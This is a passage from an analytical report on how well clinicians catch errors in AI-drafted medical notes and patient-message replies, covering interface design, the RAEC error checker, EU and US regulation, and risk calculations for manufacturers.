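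The estimate by Seegmiller and colleagues also assumes that a clinician edits until the reply says what she would have written herself. The Boston oncologists didn't edit that much, since their edited replies kept the draft's mix of content. The score therefore reflects the editing needed to make a reply fully independent of the draft, which is more than busy clinicians do. If that much editing takes longer than writing a reply from scratch, a clinician can ignore the draft or send it with less correction than it needs. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that measured time savings were inconsistent in live pilots of drafted replies, although many clinicians felt less burdened.

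### What edits and signing times reveal

Vendors and hospitals could learn something about review from what clinicians do with each draft. Hospitals have this data for messages, and the Stanford researchers matched 146,681 drafts with the replies clinicians eventually sent. Studies of scribes mostly report minutes saved and seldom report the share of notes that clinicians sign unedited. In the JAMA study, some vendors could not even tell the researchers how often each clinician used the scribe, and this figure was missing for 452 of the 1,809 clinicians.

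Complete data on edits would still be ambiguous. Two invented clinics show why.

| | Clinic A | Clinic B |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts with a serious error | 1.25% | 5% |
| Share of those errors that reviewers correct | 80% | 20% |
| Drafts in which a reviewer corrects a serious error | 1% | 1% |
| Signed notes that still contain one | 0.25% | 4% |

A vendor that monitors corrections would see the same 1 per cent in both clinics, yet patients in the second have sixteen times as many seriously flawed notes. Few edits may mean that the drafts are good or that nobody reads them closely. To tell which, someone has to count the errors in the drafts independently. Likewise, if edits decline after an update, the model may have improved, or clinicians may have come to trust it.

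The time a clinician spends on a draft is limited evidence of whether she read it. If she signs a 400-word note after fifteen seconds, she cannot have read it all, but a longer time doesn't show that she did, because she may have been on the telephone.

The delay before signing matters too, because memory fades. *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency* (Pearlman, Wan and colleagues, 2025) studied 125 clinicians who tried Abridge's scribe at the University of Chicago. The typical clinician took 24.4 hours to close a visit's record before the pilot and 17.3 hours during it. The scribe may not have caused the drop, because the scribe users did not differ from a comparison group weighted to resemble them. A quarter of the scribe users still averaged more than 57 hours. They may have read the notes earlier, but if they read them only when closing the records, their memory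 of the visit was, on average, more than two days old.

Another study of a scribe, *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden*, found that clinicians closed more records on the same day. Quick closing helps if the doctor reads the note while she still remembers the visit, but it does harm if she skips the reading. One clinician there valued the tool but said it "simply cannot create a final note" fit for closing the record and billing. Clinicians who think this have a reason to keep editing, but that reason may weaken as the drafts improve.

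### Errors that patients found

Patients who read their signed records have reported some errors that survived review in ordinary practice. Healthwatch England published its findings in July in *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), and the Guardian reported its cases of wrong drugs and diagnoses on 31 August. Besides the "null demyelination" and Prozac cases, The Next Web described a note in which a scribe had replaced a prescribed drug with a similarly named one. Another summary left out a consultant's instruction that the patient should ask for a repeat prescription of migraine medication.

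These cases include a wrong drug, a lost negation, an invented instruction and an omission, which are quite close to the kinds of error in the invented consultation. In another case, a patient who works in health care found a wrong diagnosis in a summary and pointed it out. The clinic eventually corrected it, but told the patient it was a typing error.

Healthwatch England received 44 stories through a survey open to anyone, and it says it is unclear whether scribes lead to more or fewer inaccuracies than clinicians' own notes. One patient wrote that a clinic letter was more accurate than earlier ones. Records also contained mistakes without scribes. Pharmacy Business' *1 in 4 adults have spotted errors in their NHS medical records* reports on an earlier Healthwatch England survey about NHS records in general.

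Patients probably catch these errors because a patient reads one note where a clinician reads forty, cares about every line, and knows which drugs she takes. The rarity of errors and long periods of checking hardly affect her. The Next Web considers the patient the person least equipped to know what the note should have said, which is true for a test result or a differential diagnosis but not for a medicine that nobody discussed with her.

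She can only do this if she looks, and many patients have no particular reason to. Healthwatch England also commissioned a poll of 4,039 adults in April 2026. Of the 2,795 who had an appointment in the past year, nearly 90 per cent were not aware of any scribe, either because the clinic did not use one or because nobody told them. Sixty-nine per cent of those polled said they would be more comfortable with scribes if the health professional clearly committed to checking the text. Patients with a speech difference or a regional accent may depend on that check most, because a scribe may misunderstand them more often. One patient with a communication disability told Healthwatch that the generated notes did not match what the patient remembered or had meant to say. The patient also said the practice had not acted on two letters from a speech therapist about the patient's needs.

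## Whether design can make review more reliable

Clinicians miss errors in generated drafts partly because human attention is limited and partly because of what the software shows them. If limited attention explains most of the misses, a manufacturer can do little about them, and critics are right to want products that are safe without clinician review. If the screen and workflow explain much of the problem, weak review is a fault in the product, and the manufacturer should reduce it under device law. AHRQ gives some support to the view that design matters, warning that clinicians may trust polished output too much when it comes without an explanation. It concludes that keeping humans in the loop is not enough.

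### Links to the source

The simplest remedy is to link each sentence of a draft to the part of the transcript or chart that supports it. Abridge and Epic both offer this. A doctor who doubts the word "amiodarone" can then read one line of the conversation instead of searching 1,500 words.

Links are quick enough for doctors to check part of a note in the time they have, but not all of it. The emergency physicians who used a scribe had about 73 seconds left per note after reading it once. If following a link takes five seconds, a physician could check about fourteen sentences, or roughly half of a 400-word note, with no time left to correct anything.

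Links to the transcript cannot reveal omissions, and they also fail when the transcript is wrong. If the speech recognition software wrongly transcribed a drug name as "amiodarone", the link would appear to confirm the mistake unless the software also kept the recording and let the clinician play it. In the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues, physicians mostly accepted the model's wrong answer when a cited source seemed to support it. A link to a real passage that only partly supports the sentence could mislead in the same way.

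### Marking doubtful passages

With links, the doctor still has to decide where to look. Software could help by shading the passages most likely to be wrong, such as those where the model gave its words a low probability.

*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested two ways of shading model-written code in a study of 30 programmers. Programmers worked faster and made more targeted edits when the shading marked the words that a second model expected them to change. Shading the words to which the code-writing model had given the lowest probability was no better than no shading.

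The first result probably applies to clinical notes too. A model may assign similar probabilities to "dizzy" and "light-headed", when either would be acceptable, yet assign a high probability to the wrong drug. The second method would need a record of what clinicians change, which some vendors have. But a model trained on edits like those Biro's physicians made would learn to highlight wording such as awkward greetings.

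Marking can also make review less reliable, because a doctor may assume that unshaded text has been checked. The best clinical evidence for marking is the randomised trial in which warning cues raised physicians' diagnostic scores by 7.6 points. Those physicians were weighing advice on written cases with planted errors, and such advice is easier to mark correctly than ordinary notes.

### Explanations

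Experiments with explanations provide little support for the assumption that clinicians are better able to reject a bad recommendation when they can see the basis for it. The FDA's test for decision support is based on that assumption.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases that included chest X-rays. On their own, the clinicians were right 73.0 per cent of the time. A sound model's predictions raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when a heat map showed which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model. Predictions from deliberately biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without a heat map and by 9.1 points with one. This difference could easily be due to chance, so the heat maps did not reliably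 protect clinicians from the biased predictions.

In *How Machine-Learning Recommendations Influence Clinician Treatment Selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021), 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for invented patients with depression. Their choices were significantly less accurate than their unaided choices when a wrong recommendation came with a short, easily understood explanation, the kind a busy doctor would want.

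Neither experiment used a language model, and a heat map is a crude explanation that many clinicians cannot interpret. A written argument is easier to follow, but the model can invent it along with the conclusion. AHRQ gives the example of a lawyer who in 2023 filed a brief, drafted with ChatGPT, that cited six nonexistent court cases. Nobody noticed until someone formally challenged them. An explanation helps most when the doctor can check it against something the model did not write, as a link to a source allows.

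### A step before approval

Software can also require the clinician to act before she approves the draft, for example by confirming each drug by name or committing to her own view before the draft appears.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) had 199 people make decisions with the help of an AI system. Depending on the design, some participants had to decide before seeing the system's suggestion, wait for it or ask to see it. They followed wrong suggestions less often than participants who simply saw a suggestion with an explanation, but they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy mental effort, which may be a good sign for doctors, though the participants were not clinicians.

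A portal tool could use this method with little extra work. Before showing a draft, it could ask the doctor whether the patient needs care today, this week or later, then warn her if the draft did not match her answer. In the hypothetical case, she would probably have read "black stools", remembered the blood thinner and chosen "today". The tool would also record her own judgement, which an edited draft does not show.

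Electronic prescribing shows how clinicians can stop paying attention to such steps. In *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006), van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed earlier studies and found that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of safety alerts. Many of those overrides were right, because the alerts were irrelevant to the patient, but a doctor who keeps dismissing useless alerts is likely to dismiss the next one even if it matters. A forced step therefore has to be rare or concern something the doctor would have to think about anyway. Hospitals may not choose such a design, since clinicians will like it less than one that lets them click straight through.

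### Retrieval-Augmented Error Checking

Another approach is to have software check each draft before the clinician sees it. Chen and colleagues at Stanford, whose work on portal messages gave some of the error counts in the previous section, published a detailed design called Retrieval-Augmented Error Checking (RAEC) in September 2025.

They first needed a list of errors. Physicians and researchers drew up 37 kinds, and a language model then read 1,000 real messages, with the drafted and final replies, and proposed 13 more. After a physician had reorganised the result, the list had 59 error codes in five domains:

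- clinical reasoning, such as failing to tell a patient to seek urgent care;
- communication quality and readability;
- accessibility;
- bias and stigmatisation;
- privacy and security.

When a new draft arrives, RAEC searches an archive of messages that Stanford's clinicians have already answered. The software represents each patient's message as a list of 768 numbers, so that messages with similar meanings have similar numbers. It narrows the search by physician, department and specialty, ranks the remaining messages by similarity, and retrieves up to five with the clinicians' replies. A physician who looked at the results for 56 messages rated about 86 per cent of them helpful.

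A language model then reads the new message, the draft, some details from the patient's record and these examples. It first checks the draft for errors. If it finds any, it chooses codes from the list and gives a confidence score and a reason for each. The examples show how local doctors handle similar questions, for instance that one clinic wants patients with a given symptom to telephone.

The team compared this checker with the same model working without examples. One physician's labels on 100 drafts served as the standard.

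| | Without past replies | With past replies |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts where the checker's codes matched the physician's exactly | 33% | 50% |
| Physician's error codes that the checker also found | 29% | 58% |
| Checker's error codes that the physician agreed with | 23% | 44% |

The past replies roughly doubled the checker's ability to name the right error and also reduced false alarms. This is a real gain because making a checker more sensitive usually increases false alarms.

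The improved checker was still unreliable. It flagged 36 of the 100 drafts, while the physician found errors in 57, so it missed at least 21 flawed drafts. The share it misses is probably higher than this sample suggests, because the team deliberately included many flagged drafts in the 100. If unflagged drafts in the full set of 1,570 were flawed as often as those in the sample, RAEC would have flagged at most about two fifths of all flawed drafts.

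RAEC also erred in an unhelpful direction, finding problems of clinical reasoning in fewer drafts than the physician did (36 against 54) and problems of communication in more (32 against 16). It was worst at detecting when a draft broke a clinic's own way of working, which Chen and colleagues attribute partly to unwritten rules. More than half of the codes it assigned were ones the physician had not chosen, and a doctor who received all of them would soon learn to ignore them.

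The researchers also used RAEC to compare the 132 drafts that clinicians had used with the 1,438 they had discarded. It counted 0.27 errors per used draft and 0.69 per discarded draft, so clinicians did tend to reject drafts with more errors. The errors in the used drafts were somewhat more often subtle, such as a missing instruction to seek further care. But those differences were about one percentage point or less, which amounts to one or two errors among 132 drafts, and RAEC itself makes mistakes. The differences are consistent with what other studies suggest about omissions but add little evidence.

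The researchers did all of this on old messages and did not show the flags to working clinicians, so we don't know whether a clinician who sees the flags catches more errors.

### A checker inside the product

An automated check has a better claim than clinician review to count as a risk control because it is part of the product. It runs on every draft, including the fortieth of the evening, and the manufacturer can test it on thousands of examples before selling the product. In the EU's order of priority, it would probably be a protection measure, one rank above an instruction to read carefully. If the check corrects the draft or holds it back, it works without the doctor, but if it only shows a flag, she still has to read the flag and act on it.

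The checker is weakest where it has the same gaps as the drafting model. If both models read the same faulty transcript, neither can detect that the patient said "amlodipine". If neither can read the scanned letter of 2015, neither will flag amoxicillin for the man with the penicillin allergy. Models trained on similar text may also share the same outdated information about a vaccine. RAEC has its own version of this problem because it takes its precedents from past replies. If doctors in one department have been giving the wrong advice for years, their replies will make that advice look normal.

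Shared blind spots also make layered checks less effective than their separate catch rates imply. Suppose that 100 drafts contain a serious error, the checker removes 60 of them, and reviewers catch a third of errors on average. If the two work independently, about 27 flawed drafts get through. But the errors in the 40 drafts that pass the checker are likely to be harder to catch. If reviewers catch only a tenth of those, 36 drafts get through, and review has removed four errors rather than the thirteen the manufacturer may have assumed in its risk file.

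A manufacturer can reduce the overlap by giving the checker different information, such as the pharmacy's list of drugs the patient collects. Simple software without a language model could compare that list with the note and catch the amiodarone. But AHRQ cites an evaluation in which ambient scribes introduced errors into 70 per cent of notes, so a checker that flagged every flawed note might flag most of them. It would need to rank errors by how much harm they could do.

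### Planted errors and training

Airports already test baggage screeners while they work. Software inserts images of weapons into the X-rays of real bags and tells the screener afterwards whether she spotted them. An AI scribe could test doctors the same way by changing one drug name in one draft out of fifty. When the doctor tried to sign, the software would point out the change and restore the correct name.

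Planting known errors in drafts would measure how often doctors catch errors under real working conditions, which can't be determined from edits or signing times. It would also make errors less rare. A doctor who reviews 25 drafts a day for 200 days reads 5,000 in a year. If one in a thousand has a dangerous error, she meets about five. Planting an error in one of every 50 drafts would add a hundred. A manufacturer would have to work out separately how many planted errors it needs for a reliable estimate.

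Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007) found some support for the idea in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, a follow-up to their experiments with simulated luggage. Several attempts to make volunteers miss fewer rare targets failed, but interrupting the search with short retraining periods worked. In these periods, targets were common and volunteers learned after each image whether they had been right. Their performance stayed better for a while after targets became rare again and the feedback stopped. People may read notes differently from the way they search pictures, and nobody seems to have tried retraining with clinicians who review generated drafts.

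A planted error could reach a patient's record. In the London case, the summariser began correcting a false summary but then saved the original version, and a system that plants errors would have to guard against the same kind of accident. Doctors might also resent the extra time, or learn to look for planted errors, which may not resemble the model's own.

Training without continuing feedback has a weaker record. Flawed advice still misled the physicians in the Pakistani trial, who had all taken a course in judging AI output. The trial had no untrained group, so they might have done worse without the course. But a manufacturer that cites training as its risk control would need to show how large the benefit is, and to measure it again when an update changes the software's errors.

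### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU has gone some way towards making weak review the manufacturer's problem. Article 14 of its AI Act requires providers, meaning the companies that put high-risk systems on the market, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while using them. The duty expressly includes the interface. The provider can build oversight measures into the product, specify measures for the hospital to carry out, or do both. They must enable the person in charge of oversight, as far as appropriate, to:

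1. understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
2. remain aware of automation bias, in particular when the system gives information or recommendations for human decisions;
3. interpret the output correctly;
4. disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
5. intervene in its operation or stop it.

The second item in Article 14 closely fits a doctor reviewing a drafted reply. But it requires only that she be aware of the tendency to over-rely on the system, and awareness did not protect the trained physicians in Pakistan. A provider could try to meet it with a paragraph in the user manual. The general duty to allow effective oversight is stronger, because an interface on which most doctors miss a wrong drug would be hard to defend as meeting it. Article 14 sets no detection rate, so much will depend on technical standards and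 on how strictly notified bodies apply it. It also lists measures built into the product and measures left to the hospital without ranking them, whereas the MDR ranks safe design above instructions.

None of this applies to medical devices yet. It was originally due to apply to AI in products that already need outside assessment on 2 August 2027. In 2026 the EU amended the Act and moved the date to 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the same date for products in the part of the Act's first annex that includes medical devices.

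Industry had wanted more than a delay. MedTech Europe, a trade body, says in *AI Act deal lands* (2026) that it had asked for the AI requirements to apply only through the existing device regulations. Industrial AI won an exemption after pressure from Germany, but medical devices did not, so device makers will have to satisfy the MDR and the AI Act in parallel.

Even after August 2028, Article 14 will cover a medical device only if its class requires a notified body, so a scribe that stays in Class I will be exempt. A vendor that successfully argues that clinician review keeps its product in Class I also avoids the duty to make that review effective. The Act also exempts high-risk systems already on the market by that date unless their design later changes significantly. For a scribe whose supplier replaces the underlying model every few months, the dispute will be over which replacements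 count as significant changes.

### What happened to the American rules

The United States has now cut back a related set of requirements outside device law. They came from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which certifies electronic health record systems. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals and doctors need certified systems to avoid Medicare payment cuts.

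The "safety-enhanced design" requirement made developers apply user-centred design to particular functions and test the finished result with users. Those functions included decision support (Federal Register correction, 2024) but not writing visit notes, so the requirement never protected clinicians reviewing the output of a scribe that only drafts notes.

Certified systems also had to let clinicians see what the industry calls model cards for predictive tools. According to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026), the cards covered training data, validation across demographic groups and who had funded the algorithm.

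In December 2025 ONC proposed to remove 34 of its 60 certification criteria, including safety-enhanced design, and to abolish the model cards. Raj Ratwani of MedStar Health told HealthDay that a cluttered medication list can lead a doctor to select the wrong drug. He said a physician ordering Tylenol may face 30 versions with different doses and purposes. The American Hospital Association objected to losing the model cards, which it said also described how generative applications were tested and should be used. Leavitt Partners, a consultancy for digital health companies, supported the proposals, saying the old rules put "way too much burden" on record systems.

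ONC published the final rule on 28 October 2026, effective 28 December. It removed 14 criteria, revised seven and kept 39. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) explains that the safety-enhanced design criterion remains in name. Developers now attest that they meet it, and the rule drops the provisions on testing the finished design and reporting the results. The separate criteria for quality management and accessible design remain. Altera Digital Health had expected that developers would still have to test but not report, and the final text seems to remove the testing requirement too.

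ONC has dropped the model cards, along with the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. Its reasoning was that, according to developers, most clinical users did not engage with the cards. That is believable, and the loss matters less for review than it may appear, because a description of training data cannot help a clinician with forty messages waiting find the one reply with the wrong urgency. The low use also suggests that doctors may overlook other information they must click to see, including links to the transcript, though a link is more likely to interest a doctor because it answers a question about her own patient.

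Hospital committees could have used the cards when choosing a product. Hospitals and clinicians told ONC that removing standard disclosures would leave them to vet AI themselves, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026). Many of the removed capabilities will now depend on contracts and market expectations (Legal 500, *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course*, 2026). A large hospital system can write user testing into its contract and pay someone to read the results, but a rural clinic probably can't.

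The usability change is more serious for clinician review, because testing finished designs on users was the closest these rules came to measuring whether clinicians notice what a screen shows them. ONC assumes that developers will spend the savings on innovation, but the rule doesn't require them to spend any of it on measuring how often users miss errors. The agency has said it may return to AI oversight in a later rule, and the next one, HTI-6, could be proposed before the end of 2026.

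## What a manufacturer would have to prove

A manufacturer that lists clinician review as a risk control is claiming that fewer patients come to harm because a clinician reads each draft. How many fewer depends on four quantities:

patients harmed = *N* × *g* × (1 − *d*) × *s*

*N* is the number of drafts, *g* is the share of them with a harmful error, *d* is the detection rate, and *s* is the chance that an error the reviewer missed harms the patient.

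An annex to ISO 14971 divides the probability of harm into the probability that a hazardous situation arises and the probability that it then leads to harm. If the hazardous situation is a signed draft that still contains the error, the first probability is *g*(1 − *d*) and the second is *s*. Clinician review affects only the first, while a pharmacist who later queries the wrong drug affects the second.

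Suppose clinicians review 10,000 drafts, 2 per cent of which contain a harmful error, and one missed error in twenty harms a patient. These figures are invented, but the detection rates of 25 and 35 per cent come from Biro's experiment with portal replies, where they were the lowest and highest for the four planted errors.

| Detection rate | Harmful errors left in signed drafts | Patients harmed |
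|---|---|---|
| No review | 200 | 10 |
| 25% | 150 | 7.5 |
| 35% | 130 | 6.5 |
| 90% | 20 | 1 |

Manufacturers often sort probabilities into bands, each ten times as high as the one below. To move a risk down one band, reviewers would have to catch 90 per cent of the errors. If they catch 25 to 35 per cent, a manufacturer that moves the risk down a band understates the remaining errors about sevenfold.

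The detection rate for a manufacturer's product may be unknown. When a probability can't be estimated, ISO 14971 requires the manufacturer to list the possible consequences and judge the risk from those. The manufacturer then has no basis for claiming that review has made the harm less likely by any particular amount.

### Choosing an error rate

Published error rates for scribes are mostly higher than 2 per cent, though none is exactly the rate the formula requires. The audit in *One note in three* found at least one confirmed failure in 177 of 565 notes, or 31.3 per cent. Of the 617 failures the team graded for severity, 476 were critical, meaning they would plausibly change clinical action or safety. Because some notes had many failures, these counts show only that between 6 and 31 per cent of notes had a critical failure. The consultations were mostly acted or scripted, and the scribes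 had no patient record to draw on. A record might have prevented the invented names, sexes and dates. Excluding these, 24.8 per cent of notes had at least one failure.

A second figure comes from a manufacturer, Tortus, which reports on its own scribe in a chapter of the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026). In the AI Airlock, an MHRA programme, companies test their products against open regulatory questions. Tortus looked for statements that neither the transcript nor the clinician's added notes supported, and asked a language model whether each could affect a diagnosis, a prescription or another clinical decision. With the company's safeguards switched on, 20 per cent of notes from real consultations contained at least one such statement.

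| Share of drafts | What it counts | Flawed drafts in 10,000 | Left after review at 25 to 35% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Harmful errors (invented) | 200 | 130–150 |
| 6–31% | Critical failures, from *One note in three* | 620–3,130 | 400–2,350 |
| 20% | Unsupported statements that could affect decisions, from Tortus | 2,000 | 1,300–1,500 |

The rate is lower under a stricter definition of harm. In Tortus's simulated consultations, about 1 per cent of notes had an unsupported statement that could affect a prescription, and 0.3 per cent had one that could affect a diagnosis. Two per cent is therefore a reasonable round figure for a manufacturer that counts only invented drugs and diagnoses, but it would be too low for a manufacturer that also counts omissions, which Tortus did not measure.

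Reviewers also have to catch a larger share of errors when more drafts contain them. If 2 per cent of drafts contain an error, reviewers who catch 90 per cent of the errors miss 20 in 10,000 drafts. If 20 per cent of drafts contain an error, they would have to catch 99 per cent to miss the same number.

### More drafts, and errors that are hard to see

If the risk per draft stays the same, the expected number of patients harmed rises in proportion to the number of drafts. The health system whose physicians used scribes in 2.5 million encounters would have 50,000 harmful errors at a rate of 2 per cent, and 5,000 would remain even if reviewers caught nine in ten. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*, a summary of discussions between regulators, clinicians and companies in February 2026, raises the same concern, that a low error rate before sale can still put many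 patients at risk at scale. A manufacturer therefore has to state whether its limit applies to each draft or to all patients in a year, because a limit per draft could allow any number of injuries as sales grow.

The formula is also too optimistic if reviewers miss the errors most likely to do harm. Suppose half of the 200 errors are easy to see and seldom harmful, such as a garbled word, and the other half are hard to see and often harmful, such as a missing allergy. The manufacturer then redesigns the screen, and reviewers catch many more of the easy-to-see errors.

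| | Easy to see (100 errors) | Hard to see (100 errors) | All 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a missed error does harm | 1% | 9% | 5% on average |
| Detection rate before redesign | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| Patients harmed before redesign | 0.5 | 8.1 | 8.6 |
| Detection rate after redesign | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Patients harmed after redesign | 0.1 | 8.1 | 8.2 |

The overall detection rate rises from 30 to 50 per cent, but harm falls by only about 5 per cent. A manufacturer that put the averages into the formula would have expected the number of patients harmed to fall from 7 to 5. To avoid this, it has to calculate the harm from each kind of error separately and add up the results.

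Some real errors seem to belong in the second column. One of the audited notes records an electrocardiogram as performed when the clinic had yet to arrange it. In two groups of errors like this, the scribe recorded a plan or an option as something done. The team graded 44 of the 46 findings in these groups critical. A doctor skimming the note sees a test she intended, and the next doctor may assume somebody has read the result.

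### How many planted errors a test needs

If reviewers caught all 29 errors planted in a test, the result would support the claim that they catch at least 90 per cent of errors, at the usual statistical standard of 95 per cent confidence. With a true detection rate of 90 per cent, the chance of catching all 29 would be 0.9 to the power of 29, or 4.7 per cent. If reviewers miss one error, the test needs 46 planted errors to support the same claim, and if they miss two, it needs 61.

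The test is hard to pass. Reviewers who catch 95 per cent of errors would catch all 29 less than a quarter of the time, and those who catch 99 per cent would do so about three quarters of the time. Just estimating the reviewers' detection rate is easier. If the rate is around 30 per cent, about 80 independent trials would estimate it to within ten percentage points.

These numbers assume that each trial is independent, which is not true when the same doctor reviews several errors. Suppose nine doctors in ten catch every error and the tenth catches none, so that the average catch rate is 90 per cent. If 29 doctors each review one error, they will catch all 29 only 4.7 per cent of the time. If five doctors each review six errors, they will catch all 30 whenever all five are careful, which happens 59 per cent of the time. The second test includes one more error but provides weaker evidence,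 because six catches by one careful doctor are little more evidence than one catch.

Testing every doctor with the same error causes a similar problem. If 29 doctors all notice one wrong drug name, the manufacturer has learned only about that drug name.

*One note in three* illustrates how much such repetition can matter. Its team estimated the share of suspected errors that its reviewing models confirmed, with an interval of 9.7 to 11.3 per cent if every suspected error was independent. When they allowed for several errors coming from the same consultation, the interval was about twice as wide, at 8.9 to 12.1 per cent, which corresponds to having about a quarter as much independent data. If errors clustered that strongly among reviewers, a manufacturer would need nearer 116 planted errors than 29.

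In the cleanest design, each doctor sees only one planted error. Suppose 29 doctors each review 50 notes, one of which contains an error that no other doctor sees. At 100 seconds a note, the time needed to read 400 words once, each doctor would spend about 83 minutes and the whole group about 40 hours. That is a modest amount of time for a company selling to hospitals to pay for. However, the study would establish only one overall detection rate. To show 90 per cent for each of four kinds of error, the company would need 116 doctors.

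The most relevant errors to choose are those the product actually makes. The largest group of errors in the audit involved allergy and medication information. In one note, a scribe replaced the ibuprofen a patient took for menstrual cramps with nifedipine, a blood pressure drug. In another, a different scribe recorded a definite aspirin allergy for a patient with chest pain whose answer to the allergy question was inaudible.

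Omissions are harder to plant than wrong words. Fox and colleagues made 126 attempts to remove a fact completely from a clinical note, but only 71 passed their checks. Most of the others failed because the fact still appeared elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally. Without such checks, a company could record a "missed omission" when the information was still in the note.

The manufacturer also has to decide beforehand which errors count as serious. When two language models graded the same details without a written standard, their agreement was barely above chance (kappa 0.18). Two models using a written rubric reached 0.66. Clinicians may not do much better without a rubric. According to *One note in three*, ten clinicians in another study reached only fair agreement on whether flagged documentation errors were genuine.

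### What regulators ask for now

For products that count as devices, the closest existing requirement is usability testing. Under IEC 62366-1, the international standard for usability engineering, the manufacturer describes who will use the device and under what conditions, identifies mistakes in using the interface that could lead to harm, and tests the finished interface with representative users. For a scribe that relies on clinician review, failing to notice "amiodarone" is clearly one of these mistakes. But the standard sets no minimum detection rate, so the manufacturer decides what counts as a pass.

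The FDA's 2016 guidance on human factors, the study of how people use equipment, recommends testing at least 15 people from each distinct group of users on the tasks where a mistake could cause serious harm. The manufacturer then investigates why each mistake happened. This method suits finding faults in a design, but it cannot show that doctors catch a high proportion of errors. Even if all 15 doctors caught a planted error, the result would support a detection rate of only about 82 per cent. The test could easily expose a low detection rate, though. If the true rate were 30 per cent, ten or eleven of the 15 would typically miss the error.

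In 2021 the FDA, the MHRA and Health Canada published principles for machine learning in medical devices. One is to assess how the human and the software perform together, not just how the software performs. That includes how well clinicians detect the software's errors. Five years later, participants in the MHRA workshop were still asking for clearer guidance on how to evaluate people working with AI.

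The FDA's discussion paper of August 2026, which contains 26 questions by Lenz's count (*Regulating a Moving Target*, 2026), may eventually lead to something more specific. According to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper includes the idea that functions for patients may need stronger controls than functions for clinicians. If regulators treat products for clinicians more lightly because they expect clinicians to be better at recognising errors, it would be reasonable to ask how many errors clinicians recognise.

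A maker of a plain scribe in Britain or Australia doesn't have to meet these device requirements. But according to *One note in three*, NHS England requires organisations that adopt a scribe to obtain the supplier's rate of errors and omissions and to audit their own records continuously. A hospital that follows this guidance would know *g* but not necessarily *d*.

### Monitoring after sale

A detection rate measured before sale may not last. Participants in the MHRA workshop described a "reliance bias paradox", in which clinicians stop checking notes because the scribe has proved accurate. MHRA concluded from the Airlock's pilot phase that products need monitoring after sale for over-reliance by users. Software updates could also make the measured rate out of date. None of the three scribes in the audit gave the researchers a version identifier, so a hospital might not know whether a published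 test applied to the version it was running.

Regulators have said little about what the monitoring should measure. Tortus writes in the MHRA case studies that nobody has set a standard expectation for scribes, for instance that suppliers report how often their notes contain invented content. In Australia, Harradine's slides tell scribe manufacturers to monitor continuously, but the monitoring is for functions that might turn the product into a medical device. The TGA's Tracey Duffy, who criticised suppliers' monitoring in August, also said the agency planned no new regulations or legislation, according to The Medical Republic.

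Edit rates are the easiest figures to collect, but calculating the share of harmful errors that clinicians catch also requires knowing how many the drafts contained. Suppose a scribe's logs show that clinicians corrected 60 harmful errors in 10,000 drafts. If an independent audit finds harmful errors in 2 per cent of drafts, there were 200 to catch and the detection rate is 30 per cent. If the audit finds them in 4 per cent, the rate is 15 per cent. To count the corrections, someone also has to separate edits that removed a harmful error from edits to style.

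Clinicians' edits are more useful as a warning sign. If corrections to drug names fall by half after an update, the supplier has a reason to audit a sample of the software's output immediately.

Star ratings are weaker still, because a doctor who overlooked an error, as nearly all of Biro's physicians did, has no reason to give the note a lower rating. Even ratings by people who set out to judge quality can be unreliable. *One note in three* cites a 2017 study in which raters scored 220 emergency department notes twice on a standard quality scale. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.07, close to zero.

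An audit comparing drafts with their signed versions would measure detection directly. If auditors found 30 harmful errors in 1,500 drafts and 21 of them remained in the signed notes, reviewers would have caught 30 per cent. The audit doesn't require planting errors in patients' records, and it measures review by the doctors who were at the visits, working under their ordinary pressures. Post-sale measures in the FDA's discussion paper include periodic clinician review of samples, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter. That could produce a detection rate if the samples include both versions, but a review of drafts alone would assess only the software.

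Such an audit needs a recording or transcript to check the notes against, but privacy rules push suppliers to delete these. Tortus does not routinely store audio, transcripts or notes. When its automated checks flag a note, a clinical administrator can view the note and transcript for up to 14 days before the system deletes them. Auditors could work within a similar window, but more people would then see patients' conversations.

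Finding candidate errors is comparatively cheap. *One note in three* audited 565 notes for about 530 dollars in model calls, less than a dollar a note, although clinicians would still have to confirm the findings. The team that ran the audit builds evaluation tools commercially but released the tool it used for free.

### What manufacturers have published

Tortus's chapter is the most detailed public account by a scribe manufacturer of how it controls errors in its notes. The company tested two safeguards. The Shell compares each passage of a draft with the transcript and removes or rewrites what the transcript doesn't support, and a filter guards against improper instructions typed by users. With both in place, the share of notes from real consultations containing an unsupported statement that could affect a decision fell from 39 to 20 per cent. The Shell accounted for the improvement, and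 the filter made no significant difference, probably because real users seldom type such instructions.

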